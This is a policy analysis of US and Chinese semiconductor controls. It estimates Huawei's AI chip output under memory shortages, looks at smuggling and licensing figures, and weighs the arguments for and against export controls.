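The main limit on Huawei's AI chip production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the very fast memory beside a chip's processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US restrictions on HBM took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026 and estimates that Huawei's production that year depends on four sources of memory.

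| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory that China can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore rely on foreign memory, and half use memory too slow for some kinds of work. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of around a million Nvidia H100s a year by 2028, hardly more than in 2026 and about 1% of Nvidia's expected output.

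A teardown of the 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, found dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. So some of the computing power in ChinaTalk's "Chinese-made" row also relied on parts that got around US controls, through front companies like Sophgo or smuggling.

SMIC, China's leading chip factory, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. But SMIC may have enough capacity to make AI processors in large numbers, although they are of little use without memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) a month by the end of 2025, and that millions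 of dies for Huawei's Ascend processors would take at most 20,000 of those wafers a month.

Other Chinese companies add less than Huawei. According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025, Iluvatar CoreX had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year, and Biren has disclosed more than 10,000 in use. These companies also compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM.

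Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100 chips a year by 2030 in an optimistic case where China increases its HBM production eighteenfold. That would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028, but several times China's total AI computing power today.

### Washington's rules and Beijing's

Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In 2026 Jensen Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). That figure leaves out black-market chips and reflects a time when there were almost no legal sales. Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in a single quarter.

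It is tempting to credit or blame the chip controls for the whole fall, but three policies contributed.

| Policy | Effect on China's supply | If this policy alone ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US controls on AI chips | Fewer and slower legal chips from Nvidia and AMD | Little would change at first if Beijing kept blocking imports |
| US controls on chipmaking tools and memory | Fewer and weaker chips from Huawei and its rivals | Chinese output would rise over several years |
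| Beijing's purchasing policy | Approved American chips stay out, and Huawei has assured customers | Hundreds of thousands of licensed chips could arrive within months |

Licensing records for the H200 allow a rough comparison of how many chips US controls and Beijing's policy each kept out of China. Companies applied to send about 3.4 million chips, BIS had approved 880,000 by May 2026, and about 40,000 had entered the mainland by November. Washington therefore held back about 2.6 million. Another 840,000 were approved but had not entered, most of them mainly because Beijing would not let them in.

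Buyers probably asked for more chips than they needed, so that comparison overstates Washington's role. If real demand was a third of the applications, or about 1.15 million chips, the BIS approvals would have covered three-quarters of it, and Beijing would have kept out more chips than Washington did.

Beijing also urges data centres to use domestic chips, with electricity subsidies of up to 50%, according to Tao. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) linked Huawei's growth to this push and to the stalled H200 shipments. Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

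The controls on chipmaking tools and memory probably do more than either of the other policies to limit what China can make for itself, though they have had less publicity than the disputes over which Nvidia chip China may buy. Selling China more chips while keeping these controls would give it computing power without the means to make its own replacements, whereas relaxing them might eventually let China do without imported chips.

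### What a shortage costs

Chinese companies also pay more for the computing they get. CNAS (2023) reported that chip prices in China had risen dramatically, and that new orders for chips just below the limits would take over half a year to arrive. More recent evidence on prices is thin. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and institutes cost about $30,000 each on average, although some were A100s, a model from 2020. Megaspeed paid about $34,000 per chip for a stock that was mostly Blackwells. Small buyers in China may therefore be paying nearly as much for old chips as a large legal buyer pays for new ones, but the mix of chips differs too much to calculate a premium.

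Poor software and scattered hardware may hinder Chinese AI developers more than high prices do. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Smuggled Nvidia chips have better software but come without a warranty or official support.

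Chips from different makers are also hard to combine because they use different software and number formats. An owner of 20,000 Ascends and 20,000 Cambricon chips can run separate jobs on them but can't easily train one model on all 40,000. Chinese computing power is also spread across many developers, so a national total of 2.8 million H100e overstates what any one developer can use for a large training run.

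Cunningham estimates that the final training run for a model like Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips and could in theory take five days on 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. The run would need about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. This may be a fifth or less of all the computing that a new model requires, because developers first test designs and train smaller versions. If so, the full programme would take at least 245 days on the Huawei cluster and at least 25 on the Nvidia cluster.

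Huawei's chips come closer to Nvidia's at running finished models than at training them. One Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three to five Huawei Ascend chips when answering users, and of eight to ten in training. This is partly because Nvidia's lead in memory speed is smaller than its lead in computing speed.

A large training run on Chinese chips is possible, however. Meituan, a food delivery company, reported that it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. Cunningham applies the usual rule of about six operations per active parameter per token. For 35 trillion tokens of training text, that gives

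6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

If Meituan used older Huawei chips, the run would have taken about 33 days. LongCat performs well below the best models, at around the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. LongCat is good evidence that Chinese chips can train a competent model, but weaker evidence that they can train a leading one.

### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

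In a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which he described as equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham finds this ratio reasonable for running models but too generous to Huawei for training them.

Liang's figure is small for such a prominent developer, though it is not itself a complaint about a shortage. If each B-series chip equals about two and a half H100s, DeepSeek's allocation is the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. By comparison, Megaspeed had 86,000 chips that Nvidia could find. DeepSeek also has other hardware, and Cunningham writes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

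In 2025, a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip companies led by Huawei had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei sells those chips, so its customers' choices are better evidence. They order every Ascend chip they can get, but they also rent or smuggle Nvidia chips when they can.

Even Huawei's own large data centre in Inner Mongolia is modest by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

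### How far behind are the models?

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), an August 2026 report by the research firm Rhodium Group, rated China level with the United States and its allies in AI models, but far behind in chips and cloud computing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), however, reported in late November that China's models may fall up to nine months behind.

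Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for any given level of performance to a third each year, and that everybody learns them at once. If a country has a share *s* of its rival's computing, and that amount stays the same, it will match the rival's current best model in

ln(1 ÷ *s*) ÷ ln 3 years.

According to Epoch AI's customs figures, the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China. A simple model based on that ratio would put China about 21 months behind. In the same model, a nine-month lag would mean China had 44% of America's computing power, far more than anyone estimates.

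Some of the difference comes from how developers use their chips. A leading developer's share of its country's computing power isn't fixed, so a few Chinese companies may have kept up by concentrating their computing on a few models. They have also designed models that need less computing power. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the chip shortage probably encouraged many of these savings. If so, the controls helped narrow the gap in models, although American companies can copy any method that Chinese developers publish.

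Chinese developers can also catch up through *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers. This saves them much of the computing that the stronger model's developer used. Ahmed lists both export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of the two caused it.

The timing of the controls also makes the gap harder to interpret. Many of the chips that Chinese companies bought legally before each round of controls still work, and renting the newest chips was largely unrestricted until November 2026. Chinese developers have therefore never had to work under strict controls, so a model they released in 2026 is weak evidence of what they could do under them.

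Companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train models, so China could be short of chips for serving customers even if its best models are close to the best American ones. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Low prices and free models explain part of that difference, so revenue isn't a reliable measure of the controls' effect either.

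### The case for a leaky control

The defenders' argument has three premises.

1. Leadership in AI depends on large amounts of computing power.
2. China cannot soon make enough of its own.
3. Smuggling, rental and licensed sales together supply less than China would have bought freely.

If all three are true, even a control with large leaks leaves China weaker than no control would. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* starts with the premise that advanced AI depends on computing power, and argues that the controls are about AI rather than semiconductors for their own sake. It notes that GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train and that training is expected to need millions by 2030. Kimi K3 counts somewhat against this premise, since it came close to the leading models with about a quarter of the 10²⁶ operations often used to define a frontier model. But the developers with the most chips can use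 the same efficiency gains to train a larger model.

The evidence for the second premise is strong, at least until 2028. Even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027, it would produce only 2% of Nvidia's computing power that year, down from 5% in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. In June 2026 David Feith argued on the Hudson Institute's website that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He credits much of this gap to the controls by the United States and its allies, and the evidence on memory and lithography supports his claim.

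Whether the premise about leaks holds depends on whether chips rented abroad count as a leak. Suppose again that Chinese companies really wanted about 1.15 million chips in the half-year covered by the licence applications. If smuggling continued at the 2025 pace in Epoch AI's estimate, it would have brought in about 240,000 H100e. Together with the 40,000 licensed H200s, Chinese companies would have received about a quarter of what they wanted in China, which supports the defenders. But the million H100e they could rent abroad would have covered most of the rest.

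The controls' defenders therefore have a good case that the controls kept chips out of China, but a weaker case that they kept Chinese developers from using chips before November 2026. The defenders compare what happened with what would have happened if China could have bought several million more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a scenario in which the United States exports 3 million H200s, which by ChinaTalk's count would more than double China's computing power, to about 5.8 million H100 equivalents.

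### The case against

The critics, Nvidia among them, argue from a different set of premises.

1. Chinese developers can find or build enough computing to stay close.
2. Without the controls, they would have kept buying American chips, and Huawei would have had less money and fewer customers.
3. China's dependence on those chips would have given the United States influence.

The record of Chinese models up to 2026 supports the critics' claim that Chinese developers could stay close to American ones despite the controls. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites DeepSeek as evidence that technical adaptation can make up for limited computing power, and LongCat is further evidence. But if Chinese developers stayed close partly by renting American chips, their success is also a reason to stop those rentals.

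Huawei's growth is the critics' best evidence for the second premise. Hugging Face writes that the controls correlate with faster Chinese chip production, but Beijing was pushing for self-reliance at the same time, which may explain some of the increase. In the short run, extra demand can't help Huawei much because it already can't get enough memory. The long run is more worrying for defenders of the controls. Epoch AI describes how more Chinese developers using Ascend chips would expose flaws in Huawei's software, which Huawei could fix to attract more developers. Nvidia built up its own software in much the same way. This process has barely begun at Huawei, but the controls may have started it years earlier than it would have otherwise.

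This argument assumes that Beijing would have let its companies depend on Nvidia. Its treatment of the H20 and the H200 suggests that it would not have done so for long, although it might have been more willing to if Washington had never shown that it could cut off supplies.

Influence is the hardest of the critics' premises to assess. According to Rhodium Group's later *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Jensen Huang holds that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing. But dependence gives the United States leverage only if it is sometimes willing to cut off supply, which the critics oppose. American hardware also doesn't necessarily spread American AI. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that Chinese models can also spread by running on American chips and cloud services.

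American Action Forum adds that the controls burden American companies with compliance costs and may lose them foreign customers. This is surely true of some firms, but Nvidia loses less while memory is scarce, because it can often sell a chip it can't send to China to somebody else. ITIF (2025), a study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, examines what would happen if American chip companies lost the Chinese market altogether. The existing controls are narrower, so the study is more useful for judging the risks of stricter controls than for measuring what the current ones have cost.

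### A choice of futures

None of these studies estimates what Chinese AI would look like if the controls had never existed. Rhodium Group compares two policies the United States could follow from now on. In its permissive scenario, the Trump administration makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent computing from large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the United States enforces limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. It measures the gap between the two countries as the computing installed in the United States divided by the computing Chinese companies can use, including what they rent.

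If the American total is about the same in both scenarios, the gaps also show how much computing power the strict policy would take from China.

| Year and Chinese chip production | Gap, permissive | Gap, strict | China's loss under the strict policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times | 42% |
| 2030, production grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times | 71% |
| 2030, production grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times | 40% |

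A 42% loss in 2027 fits well with Grunewald's estimate, because most of the chips the strict policy would remove are smuggled or rented. The result for 2030 depends heavily on Chinese factories, and strict chip controls would take away far more if the controls on tools and memory also hold.

These are projections, and Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two is more likely than either. The past four years have also shown that a larger gap in computing does not automatically produce a larger gap in models.

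How much a few years of shortage matter also depends on how fast AI develops. The International Center for Law & Economics brief *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* treats this as the fundamental question in the dispute. Rhodium Group frames it around recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If that soon gives the leader an advantage nobody can overcome, a shortage in 2027 could be decisive, even if it leads Huawei to build more by 2035. If progress is gradual, China has time to replace the chips it can't buy, and the customers Nvidia loses in the meantime may not come back.
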